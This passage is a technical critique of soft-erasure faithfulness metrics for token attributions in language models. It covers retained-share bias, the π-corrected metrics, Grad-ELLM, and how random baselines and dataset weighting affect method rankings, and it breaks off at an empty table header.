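This holds for any model and text if D is above 0. The versions for text generators give the same result, because the distance d(K) is 0 and d(L) equals d(0). If every score is 0, the two masks swap roles and both metrics are 0.

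Constant scores between 0 and 1 give intermediate results. In the four-word example, where the classifier adds up its evidence from "like" and "movie", a constant score of 0.9 leaves 90% of both words for Soft-NS and 10% for Soft-NC, so both metrics are 0.9. Method A, which correctly scores "like" far above "movie" and gives the other words zero, gets only 0.667.

For this classifier, the soft score splits exactly into two parts. The first is the mean attribution score, which equals the retained share, the fraction of the input that the Soft-NS mask keeps on average. The second is the gain from giving high scores to the right words. The retained share is central to the criticism of soft metrics in *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026).

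| Attribution | Retained share | Gain from choosing words | Soft-NC and Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ("like" 0.8, "movie" 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| A′ ("like" 0.6, "movie" 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.306 | 0.556 |
| B ("like" 0.2, "movie" 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 for every word | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 |
| B, squeezed into the range 0.8 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.867 |

The last row shows method B, which ranks the two words in the wrong order, with each score a replaced by 0.8 + 0.2a. This change keeps the wrong order but raises the soft score from 0.333 to 0.867, well above method A's.

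This trick doesn't work on hard tests. They use only the ranking, so B gets the same NC and NS before and after the squeeze. A constant attribution has no ranking, so the test would have to break the ties, for example by position in the text. The resulting rationale would be unrelated to the model's behaviour.

The constant attribution can be read as a claim that every word matters. This is false here, because the classifier ignores "I" and "this", though it might be true of some texts. Neither metric penalises the error, since keeping an ignored word doesn't lower Soft-NS and removing it doesn't lower Soft-NC. High scores lower a metric only when they fall on words that count *against* the prediction, because keeping those words lowers the probability and removing them raises it.

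A real network doesn't simply add up its evidence, so the split into two parts is only approximate. The benefit of retaining a larger share depends on how the model responds to partly masked text.

### Random scores on long film reviews

Huang and Chan measured the effect on IMDb film reviews with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). They computed the original Soft-NS and Soft-NC for seven attribution methods and for random scores, along with the expected number of tokens kept, which is the sum of the tokens' scores. Saliency uses the gradient without multiplying it by the embedding. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

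The last column comes from a separate hard test on the same model and dataset. This insertion test adds tokens back in order of importance, 5% at a time, and records how often the predicted class still differs from the original.

| Source of the scores | Expected tokens kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) | Soft-NC (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.172 |
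| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.134 or 0.102 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.136 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.124 |
| Input×gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.129 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 | 0.085 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.083 |

Random scores rank second on Soft-NS, behind Grad-ELLM. Across the eight rows, the rank correlation between tokens kept and Soft-NS is about 0.83. The correlation alone is weak evidence that larger scores raise Soft-NS, because a good method might also happen to have large scores. The row for random scores is better evidence, because they contain no information about the model and so can't rank second by identifying the right tokens.

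The insertion test ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order from Soft-NS. Value zeroing and attention are the two best methods on insertion and the two worst on Soft-NS, while random scores are last on insertion and second on Soft-NS. Insertion has the usual faults of hard tests, and value zeroing may benefit from its resemblance to such tests. But a method can't improve its insertion result by making all its scores larger.

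Huang and Chan conclude that higher scores on both soft metrics reflect the number of words involved rather than more faithful attribution. The table supports this much better for Soft-NS than for Soft-NC. Random scores remove about four times as many tokens as DeepLIFT does, but their Soft-NC is slightly lower (0.005 against 0.006).

The likely reason is that masking a moderate share of a long review barely changes Llama's output. Huang and Chan liken the difference in tokens kept to comparing a retained share of 0.1 with one of 0.4, which implies reviews of about 200 tokens. With random scores, the Soft-NS mask would then keep about 40% of the review and the Soft-NC mask about 60%. The output moves only 0.5% of the way to the zero baseline when 60% is kept, but almost 87% of the way when 40% is kept. If these estimates are right, the output changes sharply somewhere between the two. No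 method in the table removes enough text under Soft-NC to reach that point, so all of them score close to 0.

Score size alone does not explain Grad-ELLM's results. It keeps fewer tokens than random scores do and still gets a slightly higher Soft-NS. Its Soft-NC is more than twice as high, although it removes fewer tokens. Its lead over the gradient methods is harder to interpret, because it keeps about three times as many tokens as they do. Dividing each Soft-NS by the number of tokens kept would put integrated gradients first, Grad-ELLM seventh and random scores last. This adjustment is too crude to correct the scores, since the output doesn't change in proportion to the number of tokens kept, but it shows how little the original ranking can be trusted.

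Grad-ELLM's heat maps are dense partly by design. Attention normally uses a softmax, which concentrates the weights on a few tokens. Grad-ELLM instead rescales them to the range from 0 to 1, and Huang and Chan note that the softmax would produce sparser heat maps. Grad-ELLM's insertion result in the table is 0.134 with this rescaling and 0.102 with ordinary attention. On these reviews, the rescaling also worsened the deletion result, from 0.252 to 0.215 (higher is better). Huang and Chan suggest that a dense heat map does worse on hard tests because a little noise can swap the order of tokens. The same density would tend to help on an uncorrected soft metric.

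### The three examples from 2023

Zhao and Aletras illustrate their metrics with three texts, comparing a real attribution with a random one on each. The texts are the aliskiren abstract, the news article about softball, and a one-sentence film review about wanting to be knocked unconscious.

| Text | Scores | NC | NS | Soft-NC | Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical abstract | DeepLIFT | 0.813 | 0.159 | 0.984 | 0.904 |
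| | Random | 0.853 | 0.116 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Film review | Input×gradient | 0.131 | 0.743 | 0.339 | 0.975 |
| | Random | 0.097 | 0.787 | 0.101 | 0.557 |
| News article | Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.016 | 0.997 | 0.962 |
| | Random | 0.194 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.315 |

The real attribution wins all six soft comparisons but only two of the six hard ones. Zhao and Aletras say this is because the soft metrics use every token and its score. Larger scores for the real attribution would also produce this pattern.

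The news article is the most suspicious case because its nearly even scores earned almost perfect results on both soft metrics. If the scores were still similar after conversion to masking probabilities, the Soft-NS mask kept roughly the same fraction of every token. Keeping that fraction preserved nearly all of the prediction, while keeping only the remainder, as Soft-NC does, preserved almost none. The simplest explanation is that the fraction was large, in which case a constant score of the same size would have done about as well.

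The other possibility is that the conversion stretched the scores. Rescaling the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 turns small differences into large ones, so the mask would have distinguished clearly between tokens, and the good results could reflect real information in the attribution. The figures make it very unlikely that the scores added up to 1. If they had, each token would have kept only a few per cent of its embedding under Soft-NS, and removing the same few per cent under Soft-NC would have had to destroy the prediction to produce these results.

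The random rows provide a rough check on the size of the random scores. If these scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a and 1 − a would have the same distribution, so the two masks would be statistically identical and Soft-NS and Soft-NC would add up to 1 on average. Smaller random scores generally push the sum below 1, and larger ones push it above. The three sums are 0.41, 0.66 and 0.32, which suggests that the random scores were small. This evidence is weak because all three sums would still fall below 1 up to one time in eight if the scores were evenly spread. The sums for the real attributions are 1.89, 1.31 and 1.96, but a good attribution can raise both metrics without being large.

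### What size could do to diagnosticity

The size of the random scores could also considerably affect Zhao and Aletras's diagnosticity results, as the four-word example shows. The table gives the share of random attributions that each method beats, ignoring the noise from masking. In the first column, each word gets a random score between 0 and 1. In the second, these scores are divided by their sum so that they add up to 1, like the scores of the three methods.

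| Method | Beats random scores between 0 and 1 | Beats random scores that add up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 71% | over 99% |
| A′ | 57% | over 99% |
| B | 29% | 80% |
| Average | 52% | 93% |

Diagnosticity rises from 52% to 93% without any change in the metric, the classifier or the three methods. Hard metrics would give the same result in both columns, because dividing scores by their sum doesn't change their ranking. A mismatch in size can therefore make soft erasure look better or worse than hard erasure, depending on which side has the larger scores.

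The 2023 results don't show a simple advantage for large scores. If the real attributions had won because their scores were larger, they should have tended to win on both soft metrics. That happened only on Evidence Inference, where good attributions could have produced the same result. On AG News, diagnosticity was well above one half for Soft-NC and well below it for Soft-NS with every attribution method, and larger scores alone would not produce opposite results on the two metrics.

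On AG News, the five methods' values lie within 0.02 of each other on each soft metric but spread over about 0.2 on NC and NS. The hard results show that the methods pick different tokens, so something they share seems to determine the soft results. It could be the scaling of the scores or the random attributions they were all compared with.

To settle this, one would have to check the SoftFaith code to see how Zhao and Aletras converted each method's scores to probabilities, how they drew the random scores, and whether they converted those the same way. The most useful single figure would be the retained share for the real and random attributions on each dataset.

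A better random baseline would also help, such as a method's own scores converted to probabilities and then shuffled among the tokens of the text. Shuffling keeps the same scores, and therefore the same retained share, but removes the information about which token had which score. If integrated gradients still beat its shuffled version on the softball article, the size of the scores could not be the reason.

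### How scaling sets the retained share

How much of the text an attribution keeps often depends on the conversion rule. The two methods applied to the earlier film review, "a slow but wonderful film", rank its five tokens in the same order. One gives peaked scores (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0), and the other gives nearly even ones (0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30).

| Conversion rule | Retained share, peaked scores | Retained share, even scores |
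| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Divide by the highest score | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Rescale lowest to 0 and highest to 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the highest score favours evenly spread attributions most. The top token always gets 1, and if the other tokens score nearly as high, almost the whole text is kept. This is why method A′ overtook A under this rule in the four-word example, where its retained share rose to 0.42, compared with 0.31 for A. Rescaling so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 prevents nearly equal scores from all ending up near 1, but methods still differ in how much they keep.

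Scores that add up to 1 keep one token's worth of input in expectation, whatever the length of the text. No method can then gain from larger scores if the random baseline's scores also add up to 1. The attention scores in Huang and Chan's table can't have added up to 1, since they kept 17 tokens.

The drawback is that one token's worth is very little in a long text such as a medical abstract. Soft-NS then tests a nearly empty input and Soft-NC a nearly complete one, so both scores will often be close to 0. The size of the attribution scores no longer biases comparisons between methods, but the comparisons may depend mostly on noise, and ratios to the random score become unstable.

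ReAGent ends with a softmax, which makes its scores for a prompt add up to 1. Zhao and Shan's prompts averaged 35 to 50 tokens, so ReAGent keeps only 2 or 3% of a typical prompt unless a later step rescales the scores. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would keep half of it. If the random scores were made that way, ReAGent beat them even though its own scores were much smaller, and its results are stronger than they look. If the random scores also added up to 1, neither side had an advantage in size. ReAGent's lead over the older methods is harder to judge without knowing how large their scores were.

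A softmax also makes the result depend on the scale of the original scores. Applied to the peaked scores above, it gives "wonderful" 0.32, compared with 0.57 from dividing by the sum. If the original scores were ten times larger, the softmax would give "wonderful" 0.99 and leave almost nothing for the other four tokens. The retained share is 0.20 in each case, but the soft scores could differ a lot.

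## Does equalising the retained share make comparisons fair?

Equalising the retained share stops an attribution method from winning just because its scores are large. Huang and Chan's corrected metrics, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, rescale every method's scores so that each method keeps the same fraction π of the text. In the main experiments, every real method ranked above random scores on every dataset under π-Soft-NS, but random scores often ranked higher than real methods under π-Soft-NC.

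Not everyone uses the correction. Pramanik and colleagues, for example, ranked HETA with Zhao and Shan's original metrics. HETA's formula includes a curvature term with no upper limit, so the retained share depends entirely on the rule that converts HETA's scores to probabilities.

### Raising the scores to a power

For one text and one attribution method, the procedure is:

1. Start with scores between 0 and 1, as in ordinary soft erasure.
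2. Choose a retained share π.
3. Raise every token's score to the same power α, chosen so that the new scores average π.
4. Compute Soft-NS and Soft-NC with the new scores, averaging over 15 random masks.
5. Repeat this for every π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and report the area under the resulting curve.

Raising scores between 0 and 1 to a power α shrinks them if α is above 1 and enlarges them if it is below 1, without changing their ranking. The average score falls steadily as α rises, so a bisection search can find the right α. The search starts with one value that is too low and one that is too high, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. For example, a constant score of 0.9 needs an α of about 13.2 to fall to 0.25.

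On average, the Soft-NS mask keeps a fraction π of the text, and the Soft-NC mask keeps 1 − π.

The table applies this to the attributions from the "I like this movie" example, where the imaginary classifier relies mainly on "like" and somewhat on "movie". Soft-NC and Soft-NS are equal for this classifier.

| Attribution | Original soft score | π = 0.10 | π = 0.25 | π = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
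| A ("like" 0.8, "movie" 0.2) | 0.667 | 0.310 | 0.667 | 0.880 |
| A′ ("like" 0.6, "movie" 0.4) | 0.556 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.828 |
| B ("like" 0.2, "movie" 0.8) | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.333 | 0.720 |
| B, squeezed into the range 0.8 to 1 | 0.867 | 0.095 | 0.268 | 0.432 |
| 0.9 for every word | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.400 |

The bottom two attributions had the best original scores, and they lose that advantage completely. A constant attribution now gets exactly π, whatever constant it started from. Methods A, A′ and B already had a retained share of 0.25, so their scores at π = 0.25 are unchanged.

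The order still depends partly on π. B is slightly worse than a constant attribution at π = 0.10, because almost all of its retained share goes to the less important word. At π = 0.25, B is better, because it also keeps some of "like" and nothing of the two words the classifier ignores. The area under the curve combines such results into one number, which does not show at which values of π they differ.

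### What the power can't change

Some values of π may be impossible to reach, because a score of exactly 0 stays 0 at any positive power and a score of exactly 1 stays 1. Method A gives 0 to two of its four words, so even if α shrinks towards zero and the other two scores approach 1, the average can't exceed 0.5, and nine of the 19 values of π are higher than that. For those nine, a bisection search would stop at the end of its range, with the method keeping less of the text than π requires. The random baseline would still reach the target, because random scores almost never equal exactly 0 or 1.

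This matters most for short texts and for methods that give many tokens a zero. Suppose a conversion rule sets the lowest score in an 18-token film-review sentence to 0 and the highest to 1. The average can only range from 1/18 to 17/18, or 0.056 to 0.944, so the first and last values of π fall just outside this range. In a 200-token review, one 0 and one 1 would make no practical difference.

The conversion rule can still affect the comparison. If each method's scores are divided by its highest score before the search, A becomes 1 and 0.25, and A′ becomes 1 and 0.67. The search can't move the 1, so it adjusts only the score of "movie", to the same value for both methods. At π = 0.40, both have 1 for "like" and 0.6 for "movie", which gives them a soft score of 0.911. They would tie at every π they can reach, whereas dividing by the sum gives A the higher score each time.

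The retained shares are also equal only on average, because Huang and Chan's formula keeps or blanks whole tokens. At π = 0.5, an attribution that gives 1 to half of an 18-token sentence and 0 to the other half keeps nine tokens in every run. One that gives 0.5 to every token keeps nine on average, but in about a quarter of runs it keeps six or fewer, or twelve or more. If the model's output changes sharply once a certain amount of text is kept, the two attributions are tested under rather different conditions. The variation is proportionally smaller in long texts.

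The correction also doesn't make the metric reward scores of the right size. In the four-word example with π = 0.25, an attribution that puts everything on "like" still scores better than one that matches the classifier's weights, because both already have that retained share and the correction doesn't change them.

### Recomputed or frozen attention

Masking a token's embedding in a transformer reduces the content the token passes on. It also changes the token's query and key, which may shift attention to different tokens. A large change in the output could come from either effect.

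Huang and Chan therefore use two protocols. In their main one, which they call dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention on the masked text. In the other, fixed routing, they reuse the attention weights from the original text. This tests whether the content of the selected tokens matters when the attention weights stay the same.

Freezing attention prevents a mask from disrupting the model by redirecting its attention, but it creates a new kind of unnatural state that combines the attention pattern of one text with the content of another. Recomputing attention is closer to how people use the model.

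For Mistral, value zeroing ranked third of eight real methods on average π-Soft-NS with recomputed attention, but sixth with frozen attention. One might expect it to rank higher with frozen attention, because value zeroing and the frozen-attention test both blank a token's content and leave the attention pattern alone.

### How Grad-ELLM works

Huang and Chan introduced the corrected metrics together with Grad-ELLM, an attribution method for text generators that they adapted from one for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It combines three quantities for each token in an attention layer:

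- the token's value vector, which carries the content it passes on;
- a weight for each element of that vector, derived from the gradient of the output;
- a weight for the token itself, based on how well its key matches the query of the token that is making the prediction.

Roughly, Grad-ELLM multiplies the three and sums the products over the elements of the vector, then combines several layers and normalises the scores. Gradients show which kinds of content affected the prediction, and attention shows which tokens supplied that content.

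In one example, a long negative review contains the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM ranked the whole phrase in its top 10% of tokens, while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or words near it. This makes Grad-ELLM's explanation more plausible to a reader, but doesn't show that it is more faithful.

### Random scores come last on only one metric

Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with seven other methods and random scores on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They used long film reviews (IMDb), film-review sentences (SST2), yes/no questions (BoolQ), and the two generation tasks TellMeWhy and WikiBio. The table gives the average areas over the five datasets, with recomputed attention. (It follows the order of the paper's caption, Llama first. The paper's curves for Llama on SST2 fit this order, because they show only a narrow advantage over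 random scores.)

| Source of the scores | π-Soft-NS, Llama | π-Soft-NS, Mistral | π-Soft-NC, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input×gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
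| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

On π-Soft-NS, all eight real methods beat random scores on all five datasets for both models, winning all 80 comparisons.

The change is clearest on IMDb with Llama. On the original Soft-NS, random scores ranked second, while attention and value zeroing ranked last. On π-Soft-NS, attention ranks first (0.603), value zeroing second (0.592) and random scores last (0.551). Much of the old ranking therefore came from the retained share.

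π-Soft-NS is much less useful for choosing between real methods. Without ReAGent, the other seven lie between 0.487 and 0.505 for Llama and between 0.454 and 0.467 for Mistral. The best method also changes from dataset to dataset. For Llama, it is attention on IMDb, value zeroing on SST2, saliency on BoolQ and integrated gradients on TellMeWhy.

On π-Soft-NC, random scores do better than several real methods. For Llama, they average 0.779, above attention (0.768), value zeroing (0.766) and ReAGent (0.761). For Mistral, they beat input×gradient and saliency and tie with integrated gradients. Across individual datasets, random scores beat a real method in 33 of 80 comparisons. Fifteen of these are on SST2, where the only real method to beat random scores is Grad-ELLM with Llama (0.315 against 0.312).

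The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern. Random scores again came last on average π-Soft-NS, but they beat DeepLIFT on π-Soft-NC, 0.377 to 0.370.

In Zhao and Shan's experiments, ReAGent beat random attributions on both metrics with every model and task. In Huang and Chan's, random attributions beat ReAGent on π-Soft-NC for both models on TellMeWhy and WikiBio, two of the tasks Zhao and Shan had used, though ReAGent still beat them on π-Soft-NS. Huang and Chan used different models as well as different metrics, so the correction may not fully explain the change in results.

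### BoolQ decides the average for Llama

Equalising the retained share doesn't put the scores from different datasets on the same scale. For Llama, π-Soft-NC ranges from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ but stays below 0.82 on the other four datasets. BoolQ therefore influences the average far more than any other dataset does.

Without BoolQ, value zeroing would rank first for Llama with 0.568, just ahead of attention with 0.567. Grad-ELLM would fall from first to fourth. Random scores would average 0.502 and beat only ReAGent. So Grad-ELLM's success and attention's poor results against random scores both depend heavily on one dataset.

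On Mistral, where BoolQ scores are not unusually large, Grad-ELLM still has the highest average π-Soft-NC. But it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.004 and does not rank first on any single dataset.

With frozen attention, SST2 causes a similar problem for Mistral. The π-Soft-NC scores there range from 0.711 to 1.262, and random attributions score 1.031, higher than six of the eight real methods. Grad-ELLM has the best average over the five datasets (0.664), but without SST2 it would rank sixth among the real methods. Ranking the methods within each dataset before averaging would give less weight to the dataset with the largest scores.

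### Most methods need more than half of the text

The area under the curve also does not show at which values of π real methods beat random scores. For Llama on SST2, Huang and Chan report that most methods do so on π-Soft-NS when π is between 0.5 and 0.65, and some do so on π-Soft-NC from about 0.6 upwards. They conclude more generally that real methods beat random ones only when π exceeds about 0.5.

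This is awkward for anyone who wants a short explanation. If an attribution correctly identifies the few most important tokens, we would hope to see the benefit when the mask keeps a tenth or a fifth of the text.

Huang and Chan offer two explanations and don't claim to know which is right. The model may need a lot of context to do the task at all, in which case a test at low π is uninformative because even the best attribution can't preserve the prediction. Or the methods may put the top-ranked tokens in the wrong order, in which case the test is working and the attributions are poor.

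Llama's output on IMDb appears to change sharply once random masks remove about half of a review, which gives some support to the first explanation. If SST2 is similar, a low π leaves Soft-NS with too little text for any method to do well. It also makes Soft-NC remove too little text to have much effect, unless the attribution finds tokens that the rest of the text can't replace.

Basu and Chakraborty provide independent evidence, because they compare each rationale with random token sets of exactly the same size. They kept the top 20% of tokens and deleted the rest. On SST-2, the same film-review data, Llama 3.1's attention beat the random sets 53.2% of the time and its gradients did so 46.0% of the time. Both are close to chance, which agrees with Huang and Chan's curves at low π. (They used the base version of the model, and Huang and Chan used the version trained to follow instructions.)

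But their results for Mistral on IMDb show that a small share of the text can be enough. With 20% of the tokens kept, attention beat random sets 83.8% of the time and gradients 78.4%. A long review has many more tokens to choose from, and a fifth of it may still include several complete statements of opinion. The threshold of 0.5 is therefore unlikely to hold for every model and dataset.

The choice of replacement for missing tokens also matters. For Llama 3.2's attention on IMDb, Basu and Chakraborty found a win rate of 71.3% when they deleted tokens and 91.8% when they filled the gaps with tokens from other reviews. They think deleting most of a long review degrades the input too severely. π-Soft-NS has a similar weakness because it replaces most of the text with zeros when π is low. Giving every method the same number of zeros doesn't make the input more natural.

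### Does the metric reward dense attributions?

An attribution is dense if it gives many tokens substantial scores, and sparse if it gives only a few tokens high scores. Grad-ELLM tends to be dense, and Huang and Chan considered the objection that their metrics might favour such methods just for their density. They compared the distributions of attribution scores for Llama on IMDb and found that random attributions were the densest and most uniform, but performed poorly on the corrected metrics. They conclude that the metrics reward "calibrated selectivity" and that density alone isn't enough to score well.

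This is a good reply for π-Soft-NS, on which random scores came last everywhere with recomputed attention. It is weaker for π-Soft-NC, the metric on which Grad-ELLM does best. On IMDb with Llama, the case they examined, random scores had a π-Soft-NC of 0.412, compared with 0.437 for Grad-ELLM, and scored higher than five of the eight real methods.

The reply also relies on how dense the scores were before the correction. Raising them to a power changes this, sometimes drastically. If random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising them to the power α gives an average of 1/(α + 1), so reaching a share of π requires

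α = 1/π − 1

At π = 0.5, α is 1 and the random scores stay evenly spread. At π = 0.05, α is 19, and only about 4% of tokens have more than a 50% chance of being kept. The random attribution is then very sparse, so its poor results at low π are weak evidence about whether the metric favours density.

Even if density alone isn't enough for a good score, it might still help a method whose scores also contain some information about the model. Comparing each method's scores with a shuffled copy would test this, because shuffling changes neither their density nor the α they need.

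### From consistent superiority to no clear winner

Huang and Chan's paper changed considerably between versions. The first, *Grad-ELLM*, presented the attribution method as the main contribution and claimed it was consistently more faithful than the alternatives. The revision, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, puts the metrics first. It claims that Grad-ELLM has the best average π-Soft-NC but finds that no method dominates on π-Soft-NS.

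The revised claim fits the results much better. Grad-ELLM ranks seventh of the eight real methods on average π-Soft-NS for both models, ahead of only ReAGent. Huang and Chan take the difference between the metrics as a sign that Grad-ELLM covers the relevant evidence broadly but identifies the most important tokens less precisely than sparse methods such as input×gradient. That may be right, but the gaps on π-Soft-NS are small, and Grad-ELLM's lead on π-Soft-NC depends on BoolQ for Llama and is tiny for Mistral.

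Grad-ELLM's setup also gave it an advantage. The number of layers it combines was tuned separately for each dataset using the corrected metrics, while the attention baseline always used the last layer. If the same texts were used for this tuning and the comparison, the tuning is likely to explain some of Grad-ELLM's lead, and for Mistral even a small effect could account for all of it. A fairer comparison would choose the layers on separate texts and tune the other methods' settings in the same way.

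The Grad-ELLM paper acknowledges that the method's design is "well aligned with soft distributional metrics". The method's lead on π-Soft-NC would be more convincing if another team reproduced it with settings fixed in advance.

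## Are soft scores more stable than deletion scores?

Soft scores vary less between attribution methods than deletion scores do, but more between datasets. They don't require a rationale length, but the share of the input retained affects them in much the same way as rationale length affects deletion scores. Zhao and Aletras inferred from other results that soft scores avoid the problem of unnatural inputs, but they didn't measure this, so it remains uncertain.

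### The retained share takes the place of the length

Zhao and Aletras argued in 2023 that the length of a rationale should only affect presentation. A developer may want to show users the top five tokens or a heat map of the whole text, but that choice shouldn't change how faithful the attribution is judged to be. Soft-NC and Soft-NS meet this requirement because they use every token's score, with no cut-off.

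Every soft mask still keeps some share of the text. In the original metrics, this share is the mean attribution score, so each attribution method in effect determines its own rationale length. Huang and Chan illustrate this by plotting a curve of Soft-NC against the retained share for each method. A method's original Soft-NC is one point on its curve, and the retained share at that point differs between methods.

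The corrected metrics compare all methods at the same share π, but someone has to choose π, and the choice can determine which method ranks higher, as it did for method B and a constant attribution in the four-word example. Huang and Chan average over 19 values of π, much as DeYoung and colleagues averaged over five rationale lengths. But the usual five lengths (1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%) average 17% of the text, while the 19 values of π average 50%, so a method that finds the few most important tokens but ranks the rest badly will tend to do better on the five lengths.

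Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, give an example of how much the length can matter in a deletion test. For each of English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, they compared mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, with a BERT trained on that language alone. They also compared XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, with monolingual RoBERTa models. They used three tasks per language and the same five attribution methods as in 2023. They divided every score by the score of random attributions, so 1 means no better than chance.

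The table shows how much higher NS was on mBERT than on the monolingual BERT, averaged over attribution methods.

| Language | Gap in NS, top 10% of tokens | Gap in NS, top 50% of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.128 | −0.042 |
| Chinese | 0.093 | 0.055 |
| Spanish | 0.236 | 0.027 |
| French | 0.129 | 0.036 |
| Hindi | −0.055 | 0.075 |
| Average | 0.106 | 0.030 |

Attributions seemed significantly more faithful on mBERT in Spanish and French with the top 10% of tokens, but no language showed a significant difference with the top 50%. For attention in English, the gap between the models went from 0.225 to −0.146, so which model scored higher depended on the percentage of tokens.

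Zhao and Aletras also changed the lengths between their two papers. In 2023 they used the usual five for every dataset. In 2024 they used 10, 20 and 50%, or 1, 5 and 10% if a task's texts averaged more than 200 tokens. Soft metrics remove this source of variation. But a soft comparison of two models can still depend on the retained share if a method gives larger scores on one model than on the other.

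### Do soft masks keep the input natural?

Zhao and Aletras (2023) claim that the soft metrics are more robust to unnatural inputs, and they base this claim on diagnosticity. On Evidence Inference and MultiRC, they report that the soft metrics separated real attributions from random ones better than NC and NS did at individual rationale lengths. They suggest that deletion may have pushed these texts out of distribution and confused the model.

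That is a reasonable guess, but higher diagnosticity could have other causes, such as the sizes of the attribution scores. The guess also doesn't fit all of their results, since NC averaged over the five lengths had higher diagnosticity on MultiRC than Soft-NC did.

Huang and Chan concede that their masked embeddings may still be unnatural. They suggest that future work both control the retained share and use changes that respect the text's meaning.

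Madsen and colleagues instead kept masking whole tokens but trained the model to expect it. They left half of the texts in every training batch unmasked, to preserve accuracy on normal text. For each of the other texts, they picked a random masking rate between 0 and 100% and replaced that share of the tokens with the mask symbol. This worked on all 16 datasets, although training took roughly twice as long. On two synthetic reasoning tasks, the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly.

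They then checked whether the masked texts still looked unusual to the model:

1. They masked validation texts at random rates, as in training, and recorded the model's internal representations.
2. They masked each test text according to an attribution method's ranking and measured how unusual its representations were compared with the recorded ones.
3. They combined the results into one p-value for the whole test set. A low value means that at least some texts were out-of-distribution.

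Using the attribution's own ranking in step 2 matters because a text without its most important words may look stranger than one with random gaps. A high p-value can't prove that the texts are in-distribution, and the test is less reliable for texts with nearly everything masked, because few validation texts are like that.

These experiments covered masks that hide whole tokens, so they don't show how a model responds to partly masked embeddings. The same test would work for soft erasure if one softly masked embeddings and deleted tokens at the same retained shares, for several shares, and compared how unusual the model's representations became. If soft masks consistently produced less unusual representations, that would directly support the 2023 claim. Training with the mask symbol probably wouldn't make soft masks familiar, because that symbol has its own learned embedding and soft erasure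 uses zeros. The model would have to be trained on partly zeroed embeddings.

Madsen and colleagues also used their specially trained models to test attribution methods. They masked the top-ranked tokens in steps of, say, 10%, recomputed the attributions after each step, and compared the drop in performance with the drop under random masking. On film-review sentences, eight of nine variants beat random masking. Integrated gradients scored 31.8 when they kept positive and negative attributions apart, but 13.7 when they ignored the signs. Soft erasure needs attributions between 0 and 1, so its users also have to decide how to handle signs, and this result suggests that the decision can matter a great deal.

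The two best variants, which score 56.4 and 51.6, both mask tokens themselves. One directly searches for the masking order that does the most damage, so its high score is expected.

### One dataset can reverse a ranking

Huang and Chan ran their corrected metrics with both recomputed and frozen attention. The models and attributions are the same in both, so a change in the ranking reflects the test. For Llama's average π-Soft-NC, the ranking of the eight real methods changed drastically:

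| Method | Recomputed attention | Frozen attention | Recomputed, without BoolQ | Frozen, without BoolQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM | 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Saliency | 3= | 4= | 6 | 6 |
| Input×gradient | 3= | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Attention | 6 | 4= | 2 | 2 |
| Value zeroing | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReAGent | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Grad-ELLM falls from first to seventh, and value zeroing rises from seventh to first. The rank correlation between the two versions is only about 0.1. Most of the disagreement comes from BoolQ, where the unusually large π-Soft-NC scores shrink to between 0.57 and 0.70 with frozen attention. Without BoolQ, the correlation is about 0.8.

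π-Soft-NS was much steadier. Its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.86 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral, with all five datasets included. It has a maximum of 1, so no single dataset can dominate the average as BoolQ does for π-Soft-NC.

### Less spread across methods, more across datasets

Zhao and Aletras (2023) report the standard deviation of diagnosticity across attribution methods and across datasets. They conclude that the soft metrics "appear to be more robust" because their diagnosticity varies less between methods. Each metric has 20 diagnosticity values (five methods on four datasets), and the table adds the share of their variance that comes from differences between datasets.

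| Metric | Spread across methods | Spread across datasets | Share of variance from datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
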